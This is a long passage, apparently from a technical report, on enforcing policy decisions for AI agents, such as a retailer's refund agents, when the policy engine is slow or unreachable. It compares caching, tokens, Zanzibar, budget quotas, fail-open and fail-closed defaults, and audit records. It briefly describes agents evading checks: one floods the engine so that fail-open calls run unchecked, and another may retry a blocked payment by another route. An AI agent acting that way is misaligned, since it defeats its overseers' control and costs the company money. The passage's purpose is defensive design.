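Each query covers λT refunds, which is also the largest number that can follow a suspension. The retailer therefore can't reduce its queries without risking more refunds, and each minute added to the period saves fewer queries for the same added risk. Extending the period from 15 minutes to an hour saves three queries an hour and quadruples the possible loss. That saving is negligible for an engine that can answer 130 requests a second. The better reason for a long period is to keep refunds going during an outage.

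The formula assumes that agents work at a steady pace, but the fault that leads to a suspension may also speed them up. If agents stuck in a loop paid 20 refunds a minute, a 15-minute decision could cost $120,000.

### Working out new answers from old ones

Most systems reuse a stored answer only when exactly the same request comes again. In *The Secondary and Approximate Authorization Model and its Application to Bell-LaPadula Policies* (2006), Crampton, Leung and Beznosov proposed that a local checker could also infer answers to new requests when the engine is slow or down.

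Their example uses the Bell-LaPadula model, which gives every person and file a secrecy label. People may read files with labels no higher than their own and may add to files with labels no lower than their own, so that secrets never flow downwards. Suppose the engine has allowed Ann to read file 1, Ben to add to file 1, and Ben to read file 2. These three answers imply an order of labels:

Ann ≥ file 1 ≥ Ben ≥ file 2

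The local checker stores relations as a graph and looks for a path from the person to the file. This lets it conclude that Ann may read file 2, even though it has no list of labels and the engine has never evaluated that request.

Crampton and colleagues call a local checker "safe" if it allows only requests the engine would allow, and "consistent" if it denies only requests the engine would deny. Their checker is safe because it returns "undecided" when it finds no path, and the enforcement point can treat that as a refusal. In preliminary simulations with 100 users, 1,000 files and 10% of the answers stored, it could decide over 30% more requests than a checker that needed an exact match.

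*Cooperative Secondary Authorization Recycling* (Wei, Ripeanu and Beznosov, 2008) extended the idea by letting servers share their stored answers. When five servers protected the same resources and each had stored 10% of the possible answers, they could decide almost 70% of requests without the engine. When each of the other servers had a tenth of its resources in common with the server under test, sharing improved the result by only about 10%, which Wei and colleagues thought might not justify the added complexity.

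A compromised server could send its neighbours false approvals. To prevent this, each shared answer comes with the signed engine decisions behind it, so the receiving server can repeat the reasoning. This verification added less than 5 ms on average.

With the engine 40 ms away, the best versions of sharing cut the time by up to half compared with inference without sharing. But when everything was on one local network, querying the engine directly was fastest, because the prototype's local checker ran as a separate program and every call to it added time. Uchibeke's local check had a similar problem.

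A system that stores answers must also handle policy changes, and Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of urgency. For a critical change, the administrator sets a deadline, and the system sends a deletion request to every server that may hold affected answers. By the deadline, the administrator receives either a confirmation or a list of servers that have not replied. For less urgent changes, the system waits for old answers to expire, and for the least urgent, restarting the servers from time to time may be enough.

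With the list of silent servers, the retailer would know which payment servers might still be issuing refunds after it suspended its agents, and could block those servers' access to the bank. It would still need expiry times, because a server that has lost its connection can't receive an order to delete anything.

These results apply to label-based rules and mostly to randomly chosen requests. When some requests were much more popular than others, as is common on the web, exact matching alone did well and inference helped less. Inference also doesn't suit payments. Approval of one $400 refund doesn't imply approval of the next, because someone may already have refunded the second order. Inference could work for the record lookups that make up most of an agent's 20 calls, if access depends on stable labels or roles.

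### Tokens that carry their own limits

The centre can give the agent a signed token instead of storing answers at the enforcement point. The token might allow a particular agent to refund up to $500 on returned goods until 9:15. The agent presents the token with each refund, and the payment system can check the signature, limits and expiry time without querying the centre.

In some designs, an agent can restrict a token before passing it on. Tallam traces this idea to macaroons, which are credentials that let any holder add restrictions that nobody can remove. A refund agent could add "read only" and "expires in two minutes" before giving its token to a helper program that looks up orders. In Tallam's own architecture, an agent at the end of a delegation chain has only the permissions that everyone along the chain held, minus any that have expired.

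If the centre becomes unreachable, existing tokens work until they expire, but nobody can get a new one. The permission in a token can become out of date, and the centre can't withdraw it. The centre could publish a list of cancelled tokens, but the payment system would then depend on getting that list. Web browsers have long had this difficulty with revoked website certificates.

A token therefore lasts just as long after a suspension as it does after an outage begins. If each token lasts 15 minutes and agents renew it only when it expires, an outage could begin with anything from zero to 15 minutes left. Renewing every five minutes guarantees at least ten minutes of work without the centre, but it also lets a suspended agent keep working for at least ten minutes. The average number of refunds issued after a suspension rises from 15 to 25, and their total value from $6,000 to $10,000.

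A narrower token reduces this risk. In Fatmi's Faramesh, each token covers one exact action and expires. It also includes the policy version and a digest of the system's state at the time of the decision. In tests, all 10,000 attempts to reuse a token for a different action failed, as did all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy version. But the program that carries out the action needs recent updates from the centre to know which policy version is current. And because every action needs a new token, the agents can do almost nothing during an outage.

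### Google's Zanzibar

A company can also keep one logical service but run copies of it around the world. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes one such service, which decides who may open a Google Drive document, a private YouTube video or a Calendar entry. Each record gives a user's relation to an object, such as "Ann is an editor of this document". A record can also refer to a group, which may contain other groups, so one check can involve a chain of lookups.

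At the time of the paper, Zanzibar held more than two trillion of these records, close to 100 terabytes, with full copies in more than 30 locations. Over 10,000 servers answered more than 10 million queries a second. In one week of December 2018, permission checks peaked at 4.2 million a second and changes to permissions at 25,000. Because checks far outnumber changes, it makes sense to copy the data everywhere, which speeds up checks but slows changes.

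For checks that didn't need the very latest data, the median delay during that week peaked at about 3 ms, the 99th percentile at 20 ms and the 99.9th at 93 ms. Google measured these times at its servers, so they exclude the trip from the application. Slow checks matter because one search of a user's documents may need a hundred checks. If the delays are independent, 63% of such searches will include at least one check that takes over 20 ms. To limit these delays, Zanzibar sends a second copy of a slow database request to another server and uses whichever reply arrives first.

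Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999% for three years, which means less than two minutes of worldwide downtime a quarter. Google counted a reply as successful if it came within five seconds, or within 15 seconds for requests that needed very recent data, so the figure is good evidence that Zanzibar nearly always answered, but not that it always answered quickly. Google estimated availability by replaying a sample of real requests, excluding customers who had exceeded their quotas.

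#### The "new enemy" problem

Copies of a permission list can differ for a few seconds after a change. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add something confidential. If Bob's request is checked against a copy that hasn't received the removal, he can read the new text. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It can also arise when changes take effect in the wrong order. Alice might remove Bob from a folder and then have Charlie move documents into it. If a copy applied the move first, Bob could see the documents.

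Zanzibar could prevent this by always using the newest data, but every check would then need slow communication between distant data centres and could fail if one was unreachable. Instead, it uses timestamps and small tokens called zookies:

1. Google's Spanner database gives each permission change a timestamp that respects cause and effect. Bob's removal gets an earlier time than Charlie's edit, even if Alice asked Charlie by phone.
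2. When Charlie saves the new text, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the newest data and returns a zookie that contains the time of the check.
3. The application stores the zookie with the new text.
4. When Bob tries to read the document, the application sends the zookie with its query. Zanzibar may use any version of the access list that is at least as recent as the zookie.

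The order of events guarantees the result:

time of Bob's removal < time in the zookie ≤ time of the list used for the check

Any list that Zanzibar may use therefore includes Bob's removal. The required freshness depends on how recently the content was edited, not on a fixed number of seconds. A check on a document that nobody has edited for a year can use a slightly old list, while a check on one edited a moment ago may need data from another region. Each copy gets confirmation of how current it is about every eight seconds, so a region can usually answer by itself when the zookie is more than ten seconds old. Requests with zookies that old were about 100 times as common as requests with newer ones.

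A region that loses contact with the others can probably keep answering most checks, but not reliably for content that changed in the last few seconds. It also can't change permissions by itself, because changes need agreement among five voting copies in the eastern and central United States. Someone there who discovered a stolen account could be unable to revoke its access, most of which would still work.

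Zookies also don't make every revocation immediate. Bob may still be able to read the old text for several seconds after his removal, because its older zookie lets Zanzibar check an older access list. This usually does little harm, since he could have read the text before, but each refund made after a suspension does new harm. Refunds are better treated like Charlie's edit, which Zanzibar always checks against the newest data.

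Replication protects against the loss of a data centre but not against a bad change, which can spread to every copy. This happened in June 2025 in Google's quota system, which is separate from Zanzibar. Still, Zanzibar shows that a central service can be both fast and reliable if most of its checks tolerate data a few seconds old. Other companies can now use the same design through OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system whose *What is Google Zanzibar?* (2026) credits the Zanzibar paper as the source. Tallam considers such systems well suited to fairly stable relationships, such as who belongs to which team, and would add another component to work out what a particular chain of agents may do at a given moment.

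### Dividing a budget in advance

The retailer's $400,000 daily cap on refunds is harder to enforce locally, because each agent's remaining allowance depends on what the others have spent. Wei and colleagues cite a proven result that a distributed system can't guarantee both availability and consistency when its parts lose contact. If $400 remains and two checkers can't communicate, each must either refuse a refund that might be valid or risk breaking the cap.

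Separate quotas avoid this choice because they still apply if the network fails. But if each of the 20 agents gets $20,000 in the morning, a busy one has to stop after 50 refunds even if the others have barely started.

Handing out smaller portions during the day wastes less. Suppose the ledger gives out $2,000 at a time, enough for five refunds, and immediately counts it as spent. It then handles 200 requests a day instead of 1,000. Each agent pays about one refund every ten minutes, so an agent with a full portion can keep paying refunds for 50 minutes if the ledger fails. When the ledger runs out of money, one agent may have to refuse a customer while the other 19 hold up to $38,000 between them. The ledger can reduce this unused amount by giving out smaller portions as the total runs low.

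A crash can also tie up money. If an agent's checker fails, the ledger doesn't show how much of the portion the agent had spent. The ledger has to count the whole $2,000 as spent until someone recovers the records, because reissuing the money too early could let two agents spend it.

If the retailer suspended all 20 agents but could reach none of them, the agents could still pay out up to $40,000. If each portion expired after 15 minutes, the loss would fall to $12,000 at their normal pace, but the agents could then work without the ledger for at most 15 minutes.

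This method works for things that add up, such as money, seats or computing time. It can't show whether anyone has already refunded a particular order. For that, the retailer could assign each order to one payment server, perhaps by order number, and let only that server refund it. The server would have the full history of its own orders without checking with the others. If it failed, refunds on its orders would have to wait, but other refunds could continue.

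### When the case changes before the approval expires

Expiry times limit how long a system relies on an old approval, but the facts can change before the approval expires. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The agent still has the same authority and the approval may have hours left, but that approval no longer covers the claim.

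Bhadane and colleagues separate the approval, which records someone's decision, from the allowance, which is the system's current permission to act on it. When the system grants an allowance, it records every input it relied on, such as the amount, the evidence, the version of the rules and the approver's authority. New information goes into a log. If an entry changes one of those inputs, the allowance lapses and the system evaluates the action again. The old allowance stays lapsed even if the estimate later returns to $4,800. The system also checks the allowance immediately before payment and accepts no new log entries between that check and the payment.

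A simple check of the amount at payment time would also have caught the $7,200 claim. The method is more useful in another of their examples, an insurance policy for property worth $8.2 million. A senior underwriter approves the policy after reviewing three departures from the company's guidelines, and then an inspector reports a fourth. A check of only the underwriter's authority and the approval on file would let the policy go ahead, but the system stops it because the underwriter never considered the fourth departure.

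Bhadane and colleagues tested the design by replaying 42 cases they had written themselves. In 15 of them, a valid approval became invalid before the action was complete. The system stopped 14 of these actions. The other had to be compensated for afterwards because the facts changed after the system had sent it. A baseline system that never rechecked its approvals let all 15 through. This is a weak baseline, and Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a system that checked current policy at the last moment could catch many of the same changes. Their system also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the baseline.

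The choice of which inputs to track determines how often an approval lapses. In a stress test of five cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant updates, a version that reacted to any change in the file made 74 new evaluations and unnecessarily cancelled five approvals. The version that tracked only the recorded inputs made no new evaluations and cancelled no approvals. Fatmi's tokens, which include a digest of the state, could also be cancelled unnecessarily if that state contains irrelevant details. Tracking too few inputs is more dangerous, because an approval then stays valid after a change that should have cancelled it.

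This kind of approval is hard to check locally. A payment server that has lost contact with the log would still treat the $4,800 approval as current. Keeping each claim's log and payment check on the same server would help, as with the retailer's orders, but only for changes that someone has recorded, so the system will still pay the $4,800 if the revised estimate is in an adjuster's inbox and not yet in the log.

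## What should happen when no decision arrives?

Stored answers, tokens and portions of a budget can keep the retailer's agents working through a short outage, but they all run out. If the policy engine is still down by then, the enforcement point is holding a $400 refund with no decision on it. It can do one of five things:

- refuse the refund, so that the customer has to ask again later
- allow it, and log that nothing checked it
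- reuse the engine's last answer, although it has expired
- allow a reduced set of actions, such as refunds of up to $50, and refuse the rest
- queue the refund until the engine is working again

Reusing an expired decision extends the revocation lag by the length of the outage, so a suspended agent could keep paying refunds for hours. Queueing avoids this if the engine evaluates each refund as it leaves the queue. That check is also needed because someone may have refunded the order by hand in the meantime. The system also has to tell the agent that the refund is pending, or the agent may treat the lack of a reply as an error and try to make the same payment another way.

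### A rule for a single action

The choice between allowing and refusing depends on how likely the action is to be unauthorised and on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the action is unauthorised, *A* the loss from wrongly allowing it, and *D* the loss from wrongly refusing it. Allowing the action has an expected loss of *p* × *A*, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Allowing is cheaper when

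*p* × *A* < (1 − *p*) × *D*

which rearranges to

*p* < *D* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

| Action | *A* | *D* | Allow if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding $400 | $400 | $5 | 1.2% |
| Looking up public information, such as a shop's opening hours | $0.10 | $1 | 91% |
| Deleting a live production database | $2 million | $200 | 0.01% |

The $5 is a guess at the cost of a customer having to call back. Given these losses, the lookup should go ahead even if it is probably unauthorised, but the deletion should wait unless fewer than one in 10,000 such requests is improper.

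The retailer can estimate *p* from its log as the share of refund requests that the engine normally refuses. If that share is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $2.00 from allowing a refund without a decision and $4.98 from refusing it, so the retailer should allow the refund. If the share is 3 in 100, the expected losses are $12.00 and $4.85, so the retailer should refuse it.

An engine like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose returns a probability of violation, but that score can't simply be used as *p*. They say that their own software treats these scores as indicators of severity, because nobody has compared them with actual rates of violation. That comparison would take a large collection of past tasks, each labelled with whether it broke a policy.

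The other options change the numbers in the rule. Capping unchecked refunds at $50 reduces *A* and raises the threshold to 9.1%. Queueing replaces the cost of a refusal with the cost of a delay. If making a customer wait an hour costs the retailer 50 cents, queueing a refund for that long has a lower expected cost than allowing or refusing it when *p* is 1 in 200. The advantage shrinks as the outage continues, because a customer who has waited three days may dispute the charge with the bank.

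### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on accurate estimates of loss. If wrongly refusing a refund costs anywhere between $1 and $20, the threshold lies between 0.25% and 4.8%. The retailer's 1 in 200 falls inside that range, so the rule could favor either choice. Larger errors would not change the result in the other two examples. Even if refusing the deletion cost ten times as much as the table assumes, the threshold would be only 0.1%. The rule also compares averages, so it treats one $2 million loss as equal to 5,000 lost refunds of $400, though only the single large loss might put a small company out of business.

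An outage also affects many actions at once. Google's outage in June 2025 lasted up to 2 hours 40 minutes, and in that time the retailer's agents would pay 320 refunds. If each refund has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, the retailer can expect to lose about $640. If there is instead a 0.5% chance that a fault in the agents makes every refund wrong, the average loss is still $640, but the actual loss is either nothing or $128,000. A single cause, such as a software update, may also break the agents and the engine together.

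A limit on the total helps with this. Kaptein and colleagues propose that an organisation get as much useful work as it can from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a budget, such as 0.1. The retailer could do the same during an outage. At *p* = 0.5%, it would use up a budget of 0.1 after 20 unchecked refunds, or ten minutes, and then start refusing, so it could lose at most $8,000.

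The rule also assumes that *p* stays the same however the retailer handles an outage. If the payment system allows refunds whenever it can't reach the engine, a thief has a reason to cut the connection. Suppose a thief cuts it and submits 20 false refund requests a minute alongside the usual two. The chance that a request is unauthorised rises from 0.5% to about 91%. The retailer can't predict this rise from its log, because the log covers ordinary days.

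An agent may not need much skill to prevent a decision from arriving. The engine in Oathpost, Shaw's system, accepts at most 64 requests at a time and immediately rejects any more, which has the same effect on the caller as an outage. An agent whose calls fail open could therefore escape the check by flooding the engine with requests. In Shaw's earlier tests, including one enormous number in a call was enough to prevent a decision.

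### How web browsers handled missing answers

Web browsers have dealt with missing answers for many years. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file issued by an organisation called a certificate authority, to show that the browser has reached the right site. Anyone who steals the site's private key can impersonate the site, so after a theft the authority revokes the certificate. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the authority as it connects whether the certificate has been revoked.

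*Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on the ImperialViolet blog by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, describes a test of what browsers did when certificate revocation checks failed. Langley set up a relay that passed on secure web traffic but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer and Safari opened the sites without indicating a problem. Firefox on Windows removed a mark it normally showed for higher-security certificates, and Chrome on Windows displayed a warning that Langley suspected many people would ignore.

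Browsers failed open because answers often went missing for innocent reasons. Some public Wi-Fi networks have a secure login page but block all other traffic until the user logs in, including queries to the certificate authority. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) explains that a browser that insisted on an answer could not open the login page. The security blog agwa.name adds that authorities had a poor record of keeping their OCSP servers running and that firewalls often blocked the queries. Langley also worried about a large authority being down for six hours, which would have made much of the secure web unreachable if browsers had failed closed.

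The threshold rule supports what the browsers did. Suppose attackers cause one in a million missing answers, a visit to an impostor's site costs the user $1,000, and a blocked page costs $1. The threshold is about 0.1%, far above one in a million, so the browser should connect.

But an attacker near the user, such as someone running an open Wi-Fi network, can intercept both the connection to the website and the query to the authority. The attacker presents the stolen certificate and blocks the query, and the browser, getting no answer, connects. The check therefore fails during the attack it is meant to stop. Langley compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". If the browser failed closed instead, the attacker could only keep the user off the site, which anyone who controls the connection can already do.

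The check worked better against an attacker near the website's own servers. Such an attacker can reach all of the site's visitors but probably can't block their queries to the authority, so the visitors' browsers would detect that the certificate was revoked. The protection was still limited, because the attacker could get new certificates from other authorities.

A browser that accepts an old answer can miss a revocation. A website can attach a recent OCSP answer to its certificate so that the browser doesn't have to make the query. These answers are signed and usually valid for several days. ImperialViolet (2014) points out that a thief who redirects a site's traffic can save an answer from before the revocation and keep presenting it until it expires. The site's owner would usually notice and correct the redirection before then, so the old answer could cover the whole attack.

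#### What has replaced the online check

The online check was also slow, with a median of about 300 ms and an average of nearly a second in 2012, and it revealed to the certificate authority which sites a person visited. In a 2012 post, Langley announced that Chrome planned to stop making the check and would instead receive a list of important revocations through its normal updates. An attacker can block those updates too, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, rather than only during the attack as with an online check.

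Other browsers followed with their own lists. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes Firefox's, which covers all revoked certificates that appear in public logs, updates every 12 hours and uses about 300 kB of data a day. The median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 ms as the list took on 80% of Firefox's revocation checks. Mozilla then planned to switch off OCSP for the most basic type of certificate. Chrome's list was twice the size of Firefox's but held only roughly 35,000 of four million revocations.

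Certificate authorities have been leaving OCSP as well. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, answered about 340 billion queries a month at the service's peak in 2025. It shut the service down that August, mainly to protect users' privacy, according to Aas (2025) in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, notes that support for OCSP had been optional for authorities for two years and expects it to decline further. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers that still make the online check connect anyway if no answer comes.

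Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter, which limits the harm when a revocation doesn't reach the browser. In 2011 Langley suggested making certificates valid for only a few days, so that an authority could "revoke" one by not renewing it. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), the industry body that sets the rules, has adopted a schedule that cuts the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* confirms that the first cut, to 200 days, took effect in March 2026. Let's Encrypt now offers 160-hour certificates (ISRG, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*), but its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says that the vast majority of those it issues still last 90 days.

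These changes have made an authority's outages much less harmful. When Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates on 8 May 2026, sites that already had a valid one kept working, according to mysites.guru (2026). However, revocations now take longer to take effect. A stolen certificate can remain usable for 12 hours or more in Firefox. If a browser's revocation list omits the certificate, it works in that browser until it expires, which can be up to 200 days for a certificate issued under the current limit.

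A bundle that carries the retailer's list of suspended agents to each local engine works in much the same way.

### Refusing to answer without a record

A decision can also fail to arrive because the engine can't record it. If the engine allows an agent to pay a refund and then loses the record, an auditor can't find out who authorised the payment. Oathpost avoids this by saving each decision in a database before returning it. If it can't save the record, it returns an error instead of a decision. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests whether this works when parts of the system fail.

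The records form a hash chain, in which each record includes a short code computed from its own contents and the previous record's code. Altering or removing an old record breaks the chain, but losing the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Shaw therefore kept a separate list of every answer the client (the program making the requests) received, and compared it with the chain after each run.

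Each run lasted 75 seconds, with about 30 requests a second and a fault from the 20th second to the 40th. The 13 types of fault included killing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing the connection to it, filling its storage, and killing the engine three times in a run. Shaw did five runs with each type of fault and five with no fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The client received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 errors, and got no reply to the other 1,668 requests.

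Every decision the client received had exactly one record, and every record matched a request. All 70 chains passed verification. After Shaw removed a fault, service usually returned within a second, and always within five seconds.

Shaw also tested a weaker setting to check that the comparison could detect a loss. Under this setting, the database confirms that it has saved a record before the record is safely on disk. Shaw killed the database in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that the client had already received, and seven were lost in total. All five chains still passed verification, so a company that relied on verifying the chain would not have known that anything was missing.

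The absence of losses under the normal setting is weaker evidence than it might seem from the 125,112 decisions, because a record is most at risk in the fraction of a second around a failure, and for most types of fault there were only five failures. Shaw built both the system and the test, and did not try cutting the power.

The faults did create records of decisions that arrived too late or not at all. The client's standard software stops waiting after two seconds, and 4,548 decisions (3.6%) took longer than that. In another 287 cases the chain held a decision but the client got no reply, and in one case the client got an error instead. An auditor who finds an approval in the chain therefore can't conclude that the action took place. Shaw suggests sending the client's deadline with each request, so that the engine can stop before recording a decision if the deadline has passed.

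#### What the agents' software did

Shaw separately tested what happens on the agent's side when no decision arrives. Shaw set calls under one role to fail closed. Calls under the other failed open, but only after the software had saved a "gap marker", a note that the call was running without a decision. Over 20 runs and 17,810 calls, Shaw killed the database, the engine or a store of temporary counters, or left everything running.

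None of the 9,163 fail-closed calls ran without a recorded approval, and the software refused 364 of them. All 8,647 fail-open calls ran, 103 of them with only a gap marker. Another 65 had both a gap marker and a decision, because the engine finished after the software had stopped waiting. Anyone counting checked and unchecked actions separately would count those 65 twice.

When the store of counters failed, the engine made no decision for the fail-closed role. For the other role it made a partial decision, applying the rules it could and marking the rest "not evaluated". The retailer could also use partial decisions, since an engine without the day's total could still check a refund against the $500 limit and the list of suspended agents. But Shaw's engine usually took more than two seconds to reach a partial decision because it first waited for the missing counters.

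#### What the guarantee costs

At 20 decisions a second, the server spent an average of 28.6 ms on each decision, including 12.9 ms (about 45%) saving the record. The engine could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while answering 99 of 100 requests within half a second. That rate would be enough for about 87 teams the size of the retailer's refund agents. However, it varied from 19.4 to 63.9 over five repetitions on a single laptop that was also doing other work, so it is a poor guide to what a proper server could handle.

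The limit arises because records in one customer's chain must be added one at a time, and each delays the next by about 13 ms. Only about 2.5 ms of that is spent waiting for the disk. The weaker setting skips this wait and lost records in every run, yet on this machine it barely raised the median, to 59.6 decisions a second.

Distance between the engine and its database matters more, because saving a record takes several round trips. When Shaw added 100 ms to each round trip, the engine delivered about one decision a second while receiving 30 requests a second. A slow connection to the database can therefore leave nearly as many requests without a decision as a database failure.

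Requiring a record of each decision also means that work can stop when the record can't be saved. In the test with full storage, the engine could still evaluate the rules, but it stopped returning decisions once it had no room to record them. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a missing record would do. The retailer could probably pay a few legitimate refunds without one, but a hospital that can't show who released a patient's file may be in serious trouble.

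### Varying the response by risk

A company can choose a different response for each kind of action. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a system in which one component scores the safety of each action an agent proposes and an enforcement layer decides what to do with the score. If the score doesn't arrive in time, the enforcement layer blocks high-risk actions, such as those that are irreversible or need special privileges. It may let lower-risk actions run, but it must log them and send them for review.

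Malomgré and Simoens's system treats an uncertain score much like a missing one. In a demonstration with 15 invented messages from patients, it at first allowed 6 of an AI assistant's proposed replies and passed the other 9 to a person because its score was too uncertain or it had too few similar cases on record. After two updates to the scoring component and its record of reviewed cases, it allowed 9 and blocked 6. This suggests that better rules can reduce the number of missing decisions before any outage happens, though the researchers wrote the cases themselves.

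If failures continue, a circuit breaker moves the whole system into a more limited mode. A circuit breaker is a software switch that stops a program from repeatedly calling a service that isn't responding. Suppose the retailer's enforcement point waits two seconds for each decision. With the engine down and the lookups failing open, the 20 calls behind a refund would wait a total of 40 seconds. A breaker might trip after five timeouts in a row, apply the fallback immediately for the next 30 seconds, and then let one query through to test whether the engine has recovered. The first refund would be delayed by 10 seconds instead of 40, and the engine would have fewer queries to handle as it restarted.

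A circuit breaker that fails open when it trips is dangerous, because an attacker who blocks five queries gets 30 seconds without any checks. For a payment or a deletion, a tripped breaker should refuse or queue the request. Malomgré and Simoens leave these settings to each organisation, and their demonstrations don't include timeouts, so they support their approach with reasoning but no results.

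### Which disagreements remain

Fatmi takes the strictest position, in which Faramesh never allows an action without a decision. If Faramesh crashes, times out or has no policy for an action, it refuses the action. If the network fails, it may queue the action instead. In 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop, it refused or queued the action every time.

Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed "the only acceptable default" where regulations require an organisation to guarantee control over its agents, and they want a timeout to count as a refusal. They had the European Union's AI Act in mind and expected its rules for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. According to Shaw, an amendment has since postponed the Act's logging duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The wording Shaw quotes requires these systems to allow automatic logging but contains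 no rule on whether an action must wait when the log is unavailable.

These positions conflict less once we specify what each check is for. Google's promise to fail open applies to quota checks, while Fatmi is mainly concerned with permission to act. Fatmi's rule covers actions with effects outside the agent, so it may not apply to looking up a shop's opening hours. If a check only observes actions, refusing them when it fails would protect only the completeness of the log. Under all three positions, nobody should delete a production database or pay out a large sum without a decision.

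Faramesh would still refuse or queue a small action that has effects, such as adding a note to a customer's file, while Malomgré and Simoens could let it through and log it. The threshold rule favours letting it through, because a bad note is easy to delete. But this depends on having sorted actions correctly beforehand, which refusing everything makes unnecessary. If someone has wrongly labelled an action as low-risk, the mistake may do no harm until the engine fails, and then nothing is left to catch it.

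Designers also disagree about whether a missing record should stop an action that the rules allow. Oathpost stops the action if the role fails closed. Shaw also describes NovaFabric, a system for recording agents' work, which drops records when its collector is unreachable because its designers decided that recording must never delay an agent. Specifying the type of check doesn't settle the disagreement, since both systems record what agents do but their designers value a complete record differently.

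The hardest cases are those where refusing is as dangerous as allowing. Fatmi's safety guarantee covers only unauthorised actions that run, so Faramesh can wrongly refuse a proper action without violating it. Suppose a hospital's main database fails while the policy engine is down. Switching to the standby copy is a high-risk action, so Malomgré and Simoens' approach would probably block it too. But if a wrong switch and a wrong refusal would each cost $1 million, the threshold is 50%, and the hospital should switch if the request is more likely proper than not. It could authorise the switch in advance, under narrow conditions that the database servers can check themselves, much as a robot's designers authorise emergency stops.

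## Who may relax the checks, and on what terms?

An engineer at the retailer changes one number in a settings file, and the enforcement point starts to reuse each refund decision for 15 minutes instead of one. The policy engine gets fewer queries, and some refunds now go through during short outages. But if the retailer suspends its agents, they can pay out up to $12,000 in refunds before the suspension takes effect, compared with $800 under the old setting.

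Such a change is a relaxation, which means any change that makes checks rarer, later, staler, narrower or easier to skip. Engineers often relax checks to fix a problem with speed or reliability, and they may not ask anyone who would have to pay for a loss. One reason to treat relaxations as decisions about risk is that the gain is easier to see than the added exposure. A graph of delays or failed refunds improves the same afternoon, but the added $11,200 of possible loss appears on no graph and costs nothing until the next suspension, which may be a year away. A year without a suspension doesn't test the change, but it can be mistaken for evidence that the change was safe.

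Relaxing a check often benefits one group and puts another at risk. At the retailer, the customer-service team hears fewer complaints, while the finance department pays for the mistaken refunds. Before the market access rule, unchecked access to exchanges let stock traders trade faster, while their brokers carried the legal responsibility. In a hospital, a nurse who opens a record without permission saves time, and the patient loses some privacy.

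The opposite bias also exists. A security team that is blamed for every theft but never for a slow refund has a reason to refuse all relaxations, even those that would clearly save money. Someone who answers for both kinds of loss should therefore make the decision.

### What counts as relaxing a check

Some relaxations don't look like security changes at all. At the retailer, they could take these forms:

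| Change | Example | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing decisions for longer | 15 minutes instead of one | Up to 30 refunds after a suspension instead of 2 |
| Sampling | Checking one refund in ten | Nine in ten improper refunds go out |
| Reviewing later | Reading the log each night | Up to a day's refunds, or $400,000 under the daily cap |
| Approving broadly in advance | Allowing any refund on a recalled product for a week | Every false claim about that product in that week |
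| Exempting small actions | Skipping the check below $50 | Large refunds that someone splits into small ones |
| Failing open | Paying refunds while the engine is down | About 86 unchecked refunds a month if the engine works 99.9% of the time |

A trial setting that nobody switches off has the same effect. For a role in "observe" mode, Shaw's Oathpost evaluates every call but blocks none. If the policy would refuse a call, Oathpost logs a refusal but lets the call run, so a team that forgets to end its trial has no check.

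Relaxing one check can also make it more harmful to relax another. Checking only one refund in ten does limited harm if someone reads the whole log every night, but much more if another team has cut the nightly review to save money. Each team may have judged its own change correctly on the assumption that the other control was still in place.

### Defaults that nobody chose

Many companies never choose what should happen when a check returns no decision, because their software comes with a default. Envoy, a widely used program for routing web traffic, can call an outside service to authorise each request. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, can send each proposed change to an outside checker called an admission webhook. Gatekeeper, which is based on Open Policy Agent, is a popular one. The table gives the defaults for these products, as well as for Oathpost and Microsoft's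 login service, Entra.

| Product | Default when it can't get a decision | Where an administrator can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Envoy's external authorisation | Refuses the request | In the settings of each authorisation filter |
| Kubernetes admission webhook | Refuses the change | For each webhook |
| Gatekeeper's standard installation | Allows the change | In the same Kubernetes setting |
| Oathpost | Allows the call and records a gap | For the organisation or for one role |
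| Microsoft Entra | Extends most existing sessions and refuses new ones | For each access policy |

Gatekeeper relies on Kubernetes's own mechanism, but its standard installation reverses the Kubernetes default, so changes go ahead unchecked during a failure. An administrator who had read only the Kubernetes documentation would expect them to stop. Gatekeeper's developers had good reason to choose this, because Gatekeeper usually runs inside the system it protects. If it blocked changes during a failure and every copy crashed, Kubernetes might refuse the changes needed to restart it. Gatekeeper also periodically examines what is already running, which can reveal a bad change afterwards but can't prevent it.

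Defaults can change too. The early version of the Kubernetes webhook interface failed open by default, and the stable version, released in 2019, fails closed. A company that moved to the stable version without specifying the setting reversed how its checks would behave in an outage, perhaps without anyone noticing.

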